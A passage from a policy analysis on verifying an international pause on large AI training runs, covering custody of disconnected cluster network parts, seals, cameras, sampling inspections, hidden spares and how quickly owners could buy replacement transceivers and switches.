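- **Possession.** The IAEA legally possesses the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it.
- **Entry.** Outsiders need the consent of the IAEA's director general. Safety regulators, the site operator and emergency crews do not, but the operator must record and report each visit.
- **Security.** Kazakhstan provides the guards and may escort IAEA staff. The IAEA may add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.
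- **Costs.** Kazakhstan pays for the building, electricity and local staff. The IAEA pays for the uranium and its transport, plus a storage fee of one euro a year.
- **Loss.** Each side answers for its own mistakes, apart from nuclear accidents, which a separate treaty covers. Kazakhstan must carry liability insurance that also covers the IAEA.
- **Ending.** The agreement runs for ten years at a time, and either side can decline to renew it with a year's notice. If a breach forces the store out of the country, the side at fault pays for the move.

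The bank in Kazakhstan received its first uranium in 2019. Russia had already set up a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, with 123 tonnes under IAEA control, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*. The Angarsk reserve is closer to the AI case, because the uranium is Russian and on Russian soil. Neither government appears to have tried to seize the uranium stored in its country, but they have had little reason to, since Russia enriches its own uranium and Kazakhstan has no working nuclear power station.

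A stricter arrangement would have foreign soldiers hold the parts instead of foreign officials, as American soldiers do with the nuclear bombs kept on allied bases. When Turkey faced an attempted coup in July 2016, the authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander, but the Americans kept the bombs. Turkey is an ally, however, and the United States and China would be unlikely to accept each other's soldiers on their territory.

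An AI custodian's staff would therefore serve mainly as witnesses, since they could not stop a government from taking the parts. The main benefit over the first arrangement is a clearer signal, because an owner can blame a broken seal on a careless technician but cannot explain away expelling an international body's staff.

### Storing the parts abroad

The IAEA has had the power to hold surplus nuclear material since its founding in 1957. Where its safeguards apply, Article XII of its Statute lets it require a state to deposit any plutonium or similar material that the state's reactors produce beyond what the state needs. The IAEA must return the material "promptly" if the state asks for it back for peaceful use under those safeguards.

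The IAEA has never used this power. Between 1978 and 1982 a group of experts tried to design a plutonium store based on it, but could not agree on how easily a state should be able to withdraw its deposit. If states can withdraw promptly, the store delays them very little, but strict conditions make them reluctant to deposit anything. Designers of a store for AI components would face the same problem.

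Iran instead sent its uranium to a third country. On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, because that year's nuclear deal allowed Iran to keep only 300 kilograms. The American government said the shipment more than tripled the time Iran would need to produce material for a bomb, which had been two to three months. Iran received natural uranium in exchange, so Russia owned the shipment and did not have to return it.

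The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit the following year. Iran did not need the old uranium because it could enrich more, partly with centrifuges it had stored at home under IAEA monitoring. More recently, Kazakhstan has come up as a possible custodian of Iran's newer stockpile, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal*.

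Foreign storage of AI parts has the same limit, because an owner that cannot recover the parts will try to replace them. In the earlier example, training takes 90 days, and others need 5 days to notice a breach and 60 to respond. Recovering and reinstalling parts from a domestic store takes 30 days.

| Time to obtain and install substitutes | Warning margin, parts at home | Warning margin, parts abroad |
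|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 55 days | 65 days |
| 120 days | 55 days | 145 days |

Storing the parts abroad adds 90 days to the margin if substitutes are scarce, but only 10 if they are easy to get. It may add nothing if the owner secretly buys substitutes, because doing so breaks no seal and others may not notice until technicians start installing them.

A foreign store also depends on the countries around it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needed a transit agreement with Russia for deliveries to and from the bank. The host agreement also requires the IAEA to give Kazakhstan 90 days' notice of the property it wants to import or export, and 30 days' notice of the route. A similar rule for AI parts would delay a lawful return by up to three months.

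Storing many states' parts in one place makes that place a more attractive target. The transceivers would especially tempt a thief, because the 100,000 modules from the accelerator end of one large cluster would fit in a single lorry and cost about $45 million to replace at the prices used earlier. A rival might prefer to destroy the store, so that the other side could not resume training even after the agreement ended. Several smaller stores would reduce both risks but require more guards and inspectors.

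### Holding each other's parts

The United States and China could do without a neutral custodian by holding each other's parts. A government that refused to return its rival's parts would lose its own, but the financial loss would be small compared with the price of the accelerators. At an average of about $1,000 per module, replacing all 350,000 transceivers from a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost $350 million, while the accelerators cost billions. A state that lost its parts would suffer mainly from the delay in replacing them, which would differ between the two sides.

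A simple swap of transceivers would bind the United States more tightly than China, because Chinese firms make many of the world's transceivers. If China broke the agreement, its factories could replace the transceivers held by the United States. Huawei could also build new switches for its own clusters. If the United States broke the agreement, American firms could supply switches, but China could keep the stored transceivers and stop exporting new ones. Most accelerator designs are American, but that would not correct this imbalance, because the accelerators stay in the clusters. Export controls can limit how many new clusters China builds, but not how quickly it reconnects the old ones.

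A fairer swap would let each side choose what to hold. China could ask for the transceivers from American clusters, and the United States could ask for the American-designed switches and network cards from Chinese clusters that use Nvidia hardware. But the swap would not work for a cluster made entirely of Chinese parts, because China could replace any of them.

Tampering may be a bigger obstacle. Switches run software, and many transceivers contain small processors. Few American companies would reinstall switches that had spent three years in a Chinese government warehouse, and Chinese companies would be just as wary of switches returned from the United States. The owner could seal the crates, but a government with years to study the seals might defeat them. The holder could also learn from the equipment, some of which may be under export control. If neither side expects to use the parts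 again, the swap is little different from destroying them.

Nepal's parallel stores are a better example to follow. Each army kept custody of its own weapons and locked up the same number as the other, under the same rules. For AI, the parties should disconnect equal amounts of computing power rather than equal numbers of parts, because one side's network may need several times as many parts as the other's.

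For a large American or Chinese cluster, the best compromise is probably for an international body to hold most of the parts in the owner's country. Each party could also send the part it would find hardest to replace to another country that both accept. This might be the transceivers for an American cluster and the switches for a Chinese cluster with Nvidia hardware.

### Sovereignty and commercial objections

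Governments may object to foreign control over equipment on their own territory, especially equipment their armed forces might want. The Kazakh agreement partly answers this objection. Kazakhstan gave up possession of the store but kept jurisdiction over it, so Kazakh law generally still applies and Kazakh regulators can still inspect it. An AI store would also contain only parts that the owner had already agreed not to use. This answer is less convincing if the store is abroad, because the owner then depends on another government's goodwill.

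Secrecy is harder to deal with. The number and type of switches from an intelligence agency's cluster could reveal the cluster's size and layout. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this general problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state may have to reveal things that make it less secure to prove that it is complying. Erasing the switches' memory would protect passwords and network settings, but would not hide how many switches there are.

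Private companies own most of the clusters, and some have leased their equipment or borrowed against it. The companies would lose the use of their parts while those parts fell in value. Governments could pay them rent, or follow the Iranian example and have the custodian buy the parts. Giving the companies a right to buy the parts back at a fixed price would keep the measure reversible and settle in advance what the custodian owes if it loses them.

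### The institution in the draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets up most of the institution needed to store the parts, but does not name a custodian. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the institution. The Council can act only if both agree, and either can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. The Council members fund this body, and a director general runs it for a four-year term, renewable once.

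The technical body would have divisions for tracking chips and checking their use, among others, but none for storage. The director general could create one without amending the treaty, which already counts networking equipment as AI hardware. The new division would still need legal protection like the IAEA's in Kazakhstan. Without it, a court could order the division to hand over the parts to their owner or the owner's creditors.

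This body would not be neutral in the way the IAEA tries to be. That may be an advantage between the United States and China, since each could block a release it distrusted. But other states would be handing their parts to an organisation that two rivals control, and might insist on a seat on the Council or a store of their own.

If every release needs both governments to agree, either could also use its veto to block the return of the other's parts forever, even after a lawful withdrawal. The treaty should therefore specify some releases in advance and exempt them from the veto.

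### Rules for releasing the parts

Five kinds of release need separate rules:

1. **Danger to the store.** In a fire or flood, anyone on site may move the parts. The custodian records the move, and inspectors count everything afterwards.
2. **Public emergency.** A state asks for some of its parts for a fixed period, and inspectors from both Council members watch how it uses them.
3. **Agreed restart.** The Council approves a project or lifts the limits, and the custodian returns the parts that the new limits allow.
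4. **Withdrawal.** The state gives written notice, and the custodian returns the parts when the notice period ends.
5. **Suspected breach.** The parts stay where they are until the parties or a tribunal settle the matter.

A test for emergencies could follow the fuel bank's rules. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*, a state can draw on the bank only if its supply has failed, it cannot buy fuel elsewhere and it is complying with IAEA inspections. A state that wanted its network parts back could likewise have to show that the emergency requires training, that no approved cluster can do the work and that it has kept to the agreement. Few emergencies would meet these conditions, because hospitals and emergency services need trained models, which run without the stored parts.

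The size of the release matters as much as the reason for it. At 10^15 useful operations per second each, 1,000 accelerators would perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations in ten days, just under the draft's limit for a single training run. The draft already lets the director general make some urgent changes to its limits for 30 days without the Council's approval. A similar power to release parts from the store should cover only small releases like this one, because a fully reconnected cluster could pass the limit within hours, long before the Council met.

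Withdrawal is the hardest case, because the custodian would be returning parts to a state that may have said it will resume forbidden training. But never returning them would amount to confiscation, and few states would agree to that. A long notice period is the obvious compromise. With a year's notice, the earlier figures and no time needed for detection, the warning margin would be 365 + 30 + 90 − 60 = 425 days. But an owner that holds its own parts can break the seals without notice, which cuts the margin to 55 days, as in the earlier example.

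When the custodian returns parts to several states at once, it should send them in small batches of equal computing power. It should release each batch only after every state has received the previous one, so that a state that cheats gains at most one batch.

Disputes also need short deadlines. Under the Kazakh agreement, each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third, but each step can take six months before the president of the International Court of Justice intervenes. A party could delay the start of a case by a year, which is longer than many training runs. An AI agreement should appoint its arbitrators before the first parts go into storage.

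## Sealing, watching and counting the parts

Whoever holds the parts, the other parties need evidence that everything the owner handed over is still in storage and that the owner has not rebuilt the network with other parts. Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice at monitoring storage sites, but checking the cluster for a rebuilt network is harder.

### From declaration to inspection

The 3,472 scale-out switches of a 100,000-accelerator cluster would fit in about 200 crates, with 17 or 18 in each. Storing them would take eight steps:

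1. The owner declares every switch and transceiver it has, including spares and broken units, with the type, serial number and location of each.
2. The makers list what they sold to this owner, and inspectors compare the two lists. A serial number that only the owner lists may belong to a counterfeit. One that only the maker lists may belong to a hidden spare.
3. Inspectors test a random sample of the parts to see whether they are genuine and work.
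4. Technicians pack the parts while inspectors record the serial numbers and weight of each crate.
5. Inspectors seal the crates and photograph the seals.
6. Cameras film the crates, the doors and the loading area.
7. Inspectors return at unpredictable times to check the seals, weigh the crates and open some of them.
8. A broken seal, a wrong weight or a missing serial number starts an investigation with fixed deadlines.

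The easiest way to prove that a switch is genuine is to watch technicians remove it from a running network, since a dummy could not have carried the network's traffic. If the owner has already removed the switches, inspectors can connect a sample to a test rack and send data through them. If they test 100 of the 3,472 switches and 5% are fakes, the sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one fake. If only 1% are fakes, the chance falls to 64%, and inspectors would have to test about 280 switches to raise it to 95%.

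Some owners will not want to hand over a full list, because it would reveal how they built their cluster. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for nuclear warheads. It proposes a tracking system in which each warhead has a cryptographic identifier and each side can challenge the other's entries. The two sides can exchange part of the data as hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a record. The owner of AI parts would hand over the hash of every record on the first day. When inspectors chose a crate, the owner would show them the records for that crate, and they would recalculate the hashes. If the owner had altered a record since the first day, its hash would be different.

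Serial numbers are easy to guess, so the owner would have to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise inspectors could try every possible serial number until the codes matched. Hashing also weakens the comparison with the makers' lists, because inspectors could compare only the records they had seen. Hashing is best reserved for the few clusters where secrecy matters most.

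### Seals and cameras in use now

A seal is meant to show that someone has been in, but it does not keep anyone out. The IAEA has used the same basic model, a copper and brass cap that closes a loop of wire, since the 1960s. Scratches inside the cap identify it. To check a seal fully, an inspector has to cut it off and take it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

The replacement is a coin-sized seal of aluminium and polycarbonate with patterns etched into its surfaces. An inspector can check it on the spot with a handheld reader, which also logs who attached or checked the seal, where and when. Neither this seal nor the one it replaces needs a battery. Electronic seals do, but they can continuously monitor a loop of optical fibre and record when it opens.

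| Device | What it records | When inspectors learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Damage to the wire or cap, or a substituted cap | After the next visit and a check in Vienna |
| Passive fibre-optic seal | A change in the pattern of light through a bundle of fibres | At the next visit |
| Field-verifiable seal | Damage or substitution | At the next visit |
| Electronic seal | The time of each opening | Within minutes or hours if it reports remotely, otherwise at the next visit |
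| Laser curtain | Anything that enters a marked-off area | As for an electronic seal |
| Camera | Pictures of the area | When software or an inspector reviews them |

IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four countries, and that the design of its wireless version was final. Five facilities used laser curtains instead of sealing each cask of nuclear material separately. Laser curtains would also suit a store of 200 crates of AI components that nobody needs to touch for months. The agency had almost finished replacing its older cameras, and at seven Canadian facilities it had approved software that selects images for inspectors to review. Its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems worked more than 99.9% of the time.

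The IAEA says the cameras have tamper-indicating housings, batteries for long power cuts and three layers of cryptographic protection. The cryptography stops an owner from sending inspectors old or fake pictures. Like the code locks, new cameras and electronic seals should use post-quantum signatures. Each crate should also have a passive seal, which uses no cryptography.

The number of seals would be manageable for a few clusters but large for a worldwide agreement. Sealing each of the 200 crates and each of the cluster's 1,389 accelerator racks would take about 1,600 seals. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals worldwide in 2021, slightly fewer than 18 clusters of this size would need.

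### What the Los Alamos tests imply

Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to open sealed containers without leaving detectable traces. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (1996), Johnston and Garcia reported that the team had quickly defeated all 94 types of seal it studied, using cheap and simple tools. Most of these seals were in wide use in industry and government, and expensive ones did hardly better than cheap ones. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002), Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco reported the same result for 198 more seals, and found that electronic and other high-technology seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

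These results are old, and the studies could not have included the IAEA's newest seals. The studies also measured each seal together with the way its users inspected it. Small changes to the seal or the inspection, such as teaching inspectors which attacks were likely, often made an attack much harder, but users almost never made these changes. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, adds that few seals seemed to have been designed for disarmament, where the attacker may be a government with its own laboratories.

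An agreement should therefore never rely on a seal alone. If an owner can defeat a seal without leaving a trace, checking it more often will not help. Inspectors also have to open some crates, and a camera should monitor the seals between visits so that an attacker has to defeat both the seal and the camera. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) recommends replacing seals periodically, because a seal that stays in place for years gives an adversary longer to plan an attack and longer to benefit from it.

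The interval between visits depends on how quickly the owner could use the stolen parts. The IAEA similarly estimates how long a state would need to obtain material for a bomb by each route, and inspects routes that would take two years or less more intensively. In the earlier invented example for AI, breakout takes 120 days and others need 60 days to respond, so they have to learn of a breach within 60 days. The table assumes the worst case, in which the owner opens the crates just after a visit, and allows ten days for the check in Vienna.

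| Seals and visits | Longest time to detection | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic seals that report remotely | 5 days | 55 days |
| Field-verifiable seals, monthly visits | 30 days | 30 days |
| Metal cap seals, monthly visits | 40 days | 20 days |
| Field-verifiable seals, visits every three months | 90 days | −30 days |

The IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* gives the example of an inspector who seals a container and returns three years later. Inspectors could not leave a store of AI components that long without remote monitoring. Monthly visits are a sensible minimum even with electronic seals, in case the seals fail or the owner finds a way around them.

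### How many crates to open

Opening all 200 crates every month would be slow and would expose the equipment to dust. Inspectors can instead open a random sample. If the store has N crates, the owner has tampered with D of them, and inspectors open n, the chance of finding at least one bad crate is

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n crates from N. The fraction is the chance that every opened crate is a good one.

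Suppose the owner has emptied 10 of the 200 crates and inspectors open 50 at random. The owner avoids detection only if all 10 empty crates are among the 150 that stay closed. The chance is 150/200 for the first, 149/199 for the second, and so on down to 141/191 for the tenth. The product is about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one empty crate.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the owner could do with the missing switches. In a two-layer network of 144-port switches, each switch serves 48 accelerators on average.

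| Crates emptied | Switches taken | Accelerators they could connect | Chance of detection if inspectors open 20 | If they open 50 | If they open 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 800 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 87 | 4,200 | 41% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 174 | 8,350 | 66% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 347 | 10,400 | 89% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

If the limit is 10^27 operations, a sample of 50 crates is ample, because 8,350 accelerators, each doing 10^15 useful operations per second, would need almost four years to reach it. If the limit is 10^24, they would need only 33 hours, and the 17 switches from a single crate would connect enough accelerators to reach it in about two weeks. Inspectors would then need to find even one bad crate among 200. To have a 95% chance of doing so they would have to open 190, so they might as well check them all. Weighing every crate would be quicker but would not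 catch an owner who replaced the switches with scrap of the same weight.

Repeated visits help if inspectors draw a new sample each time. Opening 20 crates a month gives a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten empty crates on the first visit, 88% after two visits and 96% after three. But in the example others have to know by day 60, and the third visit may not come until day 90, so only the first two can be relied on to meet that deadline.

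The formula also assumes that the owner cannot predict the sample and that inspectors recognise a bad crate when they open it. If they miss one in five bad crates, the chance of detection with 50 open crates falls from 95% to about 90%. Inspectors should draw the crate numbers on the spot, with dice or another method that both sides can watch.

### Showing that the cluster is still disconnected

A full store proves only that the owner has not used those particular parts. The owner could have reconnected the cluster with others, so inspectors also have to establish that it contains no replacement parts.

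Podvig and colleagues worked out how to do this for nuclear weapons. Inspectors who count warheads need an unbroken record of where each one has been, and instruments that confirm it is real without revealing its design. Confirming that a site has no warheads requires neither, and inspectors can use much more intrusive tests because they do not expect to find anything secret. Inspectors of a disconnected cluster could similarly shine light into any fibre from a rack to see whether it comes out at another. The test would reveal no data because the fibre should carry none.

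Podvig and colleagues take most of their proposed procedures from New START. Inspectors choose a site at short notice. Within an hour, the host must stop moving anything large enough to be or hide the kind of object the inspectors are looking for. The inspectors then search every space and container that could hold one. A state that hides its weapons before each visit has to succeed every time, and satellites may detect the weapons being moved.

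Searching by size works well for switches but poorly for transceivers, which fit in a pocket. A working network also leaves other traces. In the nuclear case, Podvig and colleagues suggest looking for whatever a long-term deployment would need, such as guarded stores and trained crews. A training network similarly needs switches in racks, power for them, and a fibre in every accelerator's port.

Hiding all this from an inspection would mean unplugging the accelerators. At 30 seconds per cable, unplugging 100,000 of them takes about 830 hours of work, so even 500 technicians could not finish within an hour. But 70 technicians could unplug a group of 8,350 in that time, or all 100,000 with 12 hours' notice. The notice therefore has to be short, or cameras in the hall have to cover the period before the inspectors arrive.

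Several checks would support one another:

- **Cameras** film the empty switch racks and the aisles between accelerators. They should not need to show screens or labels.
- **Seals** hold a cover over the network ports of each rack. Ukraine used seals in a similar way when it allowed Russia to keep aircraft at a leased base on condition that they could not carry nuclear weapons. In June 2009, inspectors examined 17 Su-24 bombers there, including seals that presumably blocked the installation of arming equipment.
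- **Power meters** measure the supply to the switch racks, which should be zero. At 7 kilowatts each, 3,472 ordinary switches would draw about 24 megawatts.
- **Port inspections** check a random sample of racks for cables. If the owner has reconnected 8,350 accelerators, which fill 116 of the 1,389 racks, inspecting 35 racks gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one.
- **Gate checks** search deliveries for network equipment, as inspectors did at missile plants under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.
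- **Challenge visits** let inspectors enter other rooms and buildings at short notice. An owner might run fibres out of the hall to switches next door.

A meter on the whole building is much less useful than one on the switch racks, because an owner could disguise the power swings of training with batteries or meaningless calculations. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would find it difficult to classify chips' work from power draw if a government were trying to deceive them. They think this might become feasible if inspectors had brief access to the code to learn what each permitted job looks like. Without that access, inspectors could treat an odd power reading as a reason to visit, but not as evidence of a breach.

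Sealing the racks would take more work than the other checks, because technicians have to open them for repairs. If each rack needs two repairs a year, technicians will open seven or eight racks a day across the cluster. Sweden faces a similar problem at its planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where staff will handle sealed casks about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers letting the site's own staff apply and remove the seals, since sending an inspector each time would be onerous. In a data centre, the owner's technicians could do the same on camera, with an electronic seal recording the time. Inspectors would later compare the footage with the seal's record and visit some of the racks.

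Confirming that the parts are absent from the racks also takes fewer inspections than confirming that they are still in the store. In the examples above, inspectors would open 50 of 200 crates to detect the theft of 174 switches, but only 35 of 1,389 racks to detect the network those switches could form. Inspecting the racks would also detect a network made of parts that had never been in the store. However, it detects a breach only after technicians have begun to reconnect the cluster, while a broken seal on the store can alert inspectors earlier.

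### Spares, decoys and swapped units

The checks so far rely on an honest declaration. An owner who planned to cheat would probably start before the first inspection by leaving some switches off the list.

Inspectors can look for these with simple bookkeeping:

unexplained units = units bought − units in the store − units in permitted use − units sold, returned or destroyed

Suppose the makers sold an owner 3,800 switches. The store has 3,472, permitted networks use 200, and the owner has proof that it returned or scrapped 100. That leaves 28 unexplained, less than 1% of the total. The discrepancy may be only a clerical error, but 28 switches could connect about 1,340 accelerators, enough to perform 10^24 operations in nine days. The IAEA does a similar calculation at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, and also has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

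This method depends on honest makers. If the maker and the owner are in the same country, its government could falsify both lists. Other evidence, such as customs records, repair invoices and interviews with staff, would make this harder. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI, including those about chip production. Yet checking records will not uncover every hidden switch, and the owner may buy more later, so inspectors still have to watch the cluster.

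Legitimate spares are easier to control after a separation. The training network is not running, so it needs no replacements, and all of its spares should go into the store. The storage and management networks still need some. The agreement could allow enough spares for a few months of normal failures and require that they be kept in a sealed cabinet and, where possible, be models that do not fit the training network.

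An owner could fill the crates with decoys and broken units and keep the working switches. An empty case with a copied label passes a count of serial numbers, and a dead switch also passes a weight check. Watching the removal prevents both tricks for parts taken from the running network, but inspectors have to power on and test a sample of the other declared parts.

A technician can also cheat later by reporting that a good switch in a permitted network has failed, drawing a replacement from the cabinet and hiding the good one. Requiring a broken unit in exchange for each spare prevents this only if the custodian checks the broken unit's serial number and confirms that it has failed. Failed units should then stay in the store or be shredded while inspectors watch. If a site's failure rate is well above the maker's normal figure, inspectors should ask why.

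### Resolving false alarms

Most alarms will be false. White and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories designed a seal whose contents turn black when air gets in. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour by mistake when it left the laboratory's airless chamber, and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. Others darkened over three or four months until they looked tampered with. A finished product should do far better, but if only 1% of the cluster's 1,600 seals gave a false alarm each year, inspectors would still have 16 to investigate.

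Combining different devices helps distinguish real alarms from false ones. If a seal and a camera each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently of each other, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Two alarms together therefore call for an immediate visit, while the response to a single alarm can start with a look at the recordings. In practice, a power cut or a flood could also set off both devices at once.

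An investigation could proceed in stages:

1. Within hours, inspectors compare the alarm with camera pictures and power readings from the same time.
2. If these do not explain it, inspectors visit within a day or two. Nobody moves anything near the seal until they arrive.
3. They photograph the seal, remove it for examination and attach a new one.
4. They open the crate or rack and compare its contents with the declaration.
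5. If something is missing, they inspect every other crate and the cluster's ports, and report to all parties.

In the later stages, inspectors enter places where they could learn a cluster's layout, its number of accelerators or its customers' names. Pomper and colleagues rank inspection methods by intrusiveness, based on how close inspectors come, how sensitive the data are, and how much the inspection burdens the host. In the foreword, former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller notes that each side must accept at its own bases whatever it demands at the other's. This discourages both from asking for more than they need.

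Inspection is much less risky if the instrument can measure only one thing. Under New START, an inspector could check whether an object on a missile was nuclear by using a detector that only counted neutrons, while a soft cover hid the object's shape. If the natural background averaged 100 counts, the object passed as non-nuclear if it gave no more than about 140. In a data centre, a light meter can show whether a fibre is in use without reading the data. The owner can cover neighbouring racks and switch off screens, and disputed photographs can stay on site in a safe that needs a key from each side.

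The owner may still refuse entry, perhaps for a real security reason. The agreement should let the owner offer another way to answer the question, such as bringing the crate outside, but only within a fixed time. Otherwise the owner could finish reconnecting the cluster while the two sides argue over access.

Inspectors who lose access may be unable to reach a conclusion, as happened in Iran. In March 2026 the head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that Iran was still letting inspectors into facilities that the attacks of June 2025 had not damaged, but had not provided other reports and access that its agreement required. According to a 2026 IAEA board document, the agency could not reach a conclusion in its annual report for 2025. A year without a conclusion would be too long for an AI cluster that could finish a forbidden run within months. An AI agreement should treat a loss of access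 as a breach after a few days, unless the owner can show by other means that the cluster is still disconnected.

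## Replacing withheld parts from commercial supply

A sealed store delays an owner only if the owner cannot get the same parts sooner elsewhere. Transceivers are hard to buy in 2026 because customers reserve most of the output in advance. But factories make so many that a few days' production would refit a large cluster.

### Who makes transceivers

AI clusters use modules that carry at least 400 gigabits per second. According to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026), manufacturers shipped more than 42 million 400-gigabit and 800-gigabit modules in 2025. Shipments of 1.6-terabit modules began to grow only towards the end of the year.

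Manufacturers shipped almost 20 million of these optical modules in the first quarter of 2026. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) forecasts that 800-gigabit shipments will more than double over the year and that 1.6-terabit shipments will exceed 10 million. This implies at least 50 million modules of 800 gigabits or more in 2026, or about 4.2 million a month. TrendForce's forecasts imply a similar total of about 55 million. I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* reports that TrendForce expects shipments of more than 92 million transceivers of all speeds. TrendForce expects the faster ones to make up over 60% of these.

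Chinese companies dominate the market for data-centre optical components. Innolight had 34% of worldwide revenue in the first quarter and Eoptolink about 14%, according to Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026). Chinese suppliers together had roughly 60%. The American company Coherent came third in 2025, and Applied Optoelectronics, another American maker, had only about 1% in early 2026. A supplier's nationality doesn't determine where its modules are made, since Innolight also builds them in Southeast Asia and Coherent makes some of its own in China.

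### Lasers and indium phosphide

The worldwide shortage starts with the lasers. Silicon can guide and modulate light but cannot generate it efficiently, so nearly all fast modules that send light more than about 100 metres use lasers made from indium phosphide, a brittle and expensive semiconductor. Many use electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs), which combine the laser and the modulator on one chip. I-Connect007 reports that three companies, Lumentum and Broadcom of the United States and Mitsubishi Electric of Japan, have about 72% of the EML market.

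Nvidia has reserved much of the EML output, pushing delivery times beyond 2027, according to I-Connect007's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain*. In mid-2026, Lumentum was shipping over 30% less than its customers wanted, though it expected to raise output by half within a year. In March 2026, Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent in return for access to future production.

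Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* (2026) cites analysts who expect it to continue beyond 2027. In April, the research firm LightCounting expected it to be over by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Coherent's progress supports the more optimistic view. The company is moving from 3-inch wafers to 6-inch wafers, each of which yields more than four times as many devices, and it expected to double its capacity a quarter ahead of schedule. The strongest warnings come from the chief executive of Lumentum, which profits from the shortage.

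Manufacturers can also design around a scarce laser. An 800-gigabit module with 100-gigabit EMLs needs eight of them. In a silicon photonics module, a simpler laser shines continuously and a silicon chip modulates the light, so one laser can serve several channels. Nearly all 1.6-terabit modules already work this way. The laser shortage may end in two years, so an agreement meant to last ten years should not depend on it.

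### How long a refit would take

The 100,000-accelerator cluster described earlier needs about 350,000 modules, or 8% of one month's world output. All the world's factories together make that many in two and a half days. How long the owner would wait depends on its share of that output:

replacement time = modules needed ÷ (monthly world output × buyer's share)

The shares below are assumptions. In an open market, the owner can buy 10% of world output. In a tight market, other customers have reserved nearly all of it, and the owner gets 1%. In a controlled market, manufacturers sell only to approved buyers, and 0.1% leaks out.

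| Market | Modules the owner can get each month | All 350,000 modules | Only the 100,000 at the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 420,000 | 25 days | 7 days |
| Tight | 42,000 | 8 months | 2.4 months |
| Controlled | 4,200 | 7 years | 2 years |

The tight case probably overstates the delay for the largest cluster owners, who matter most, because they have already reserved supply. TrendForce expects Google's nearly 4 million TPUs for 2026 to need more than 6 million fast modules, according to I-Connect007's *Google’s High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%*. That is about 500,000 a month. A company buying at that rate could collect 350,000 modules in three weeks by delaying its new clusters. A government could also order manufacturers on its territory to serve it first, as the US government can under the Defense Production Act.

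The agreement itself could also end the shortage. Most of the growth in demand comes from AI clusters. If governments stopped building clusters for training, factories that had expanded to make more than 4 million modules a month would have spare capacity, and modules could become easy to buy.

Refitting many clusters at once would take much longer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. At 3.5 modules per chip, reconnecting them all would take about 17 months of world module output. A violator would need to reconnect only a fraction of them. A million chips would require 3.5 million modules, or 25 days of world output.

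### Switches

Switches are harder to replace than transceivers because few companies can make their chips. Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco design most of the fastest ones and depend mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that no competitor matches its advanced packaging in scale or yield. China has its own designers, including Huawei and Centec, but Centec's fastest established chip has about a quarter of the capacity of Broadcom's newest.

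World output of switches is also large relative to one cluster's needs. The example cluster has about 100 transceivers for each of its 3,472 switches. If this ratio held worldwide, 4.2 million transceivers a month would go with about 42,000 large switches, and the cluster would need about 8% of a month's switch output, as with transceivers. This is only a rough guide, because ordinary data centres use smaller switches.

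A finished switch in a distributor's warehouse could arrive within days. If the chips are available, contract manufacturers could probably assemble a few thousand switches in weeks. If the chips have to be made first, processing the wafers takes three months or more, and packaging, testing and assembly bring the total to about half a year, assuming TSMC has capacity for the order. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, many buyers waited close to a year or longer for data-centre switches.

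Switch chips are a better point of control than transceivers because a government that lost access to TSMC could not quickly build a replacement factory, while a transceiver company can expand by adding assembly lines and buying lasers.

### Transformers, power equipment and memory

Large power transformers take the longest to replace. In 2025, buyers in the United States commonly waited two to three years for one, and sometimes four. Few factories make them, each one is built to order, and power companies want them for new lines and power stations as well as for data centres. They are still a poor choice for the withheld part, because inference needs them too.

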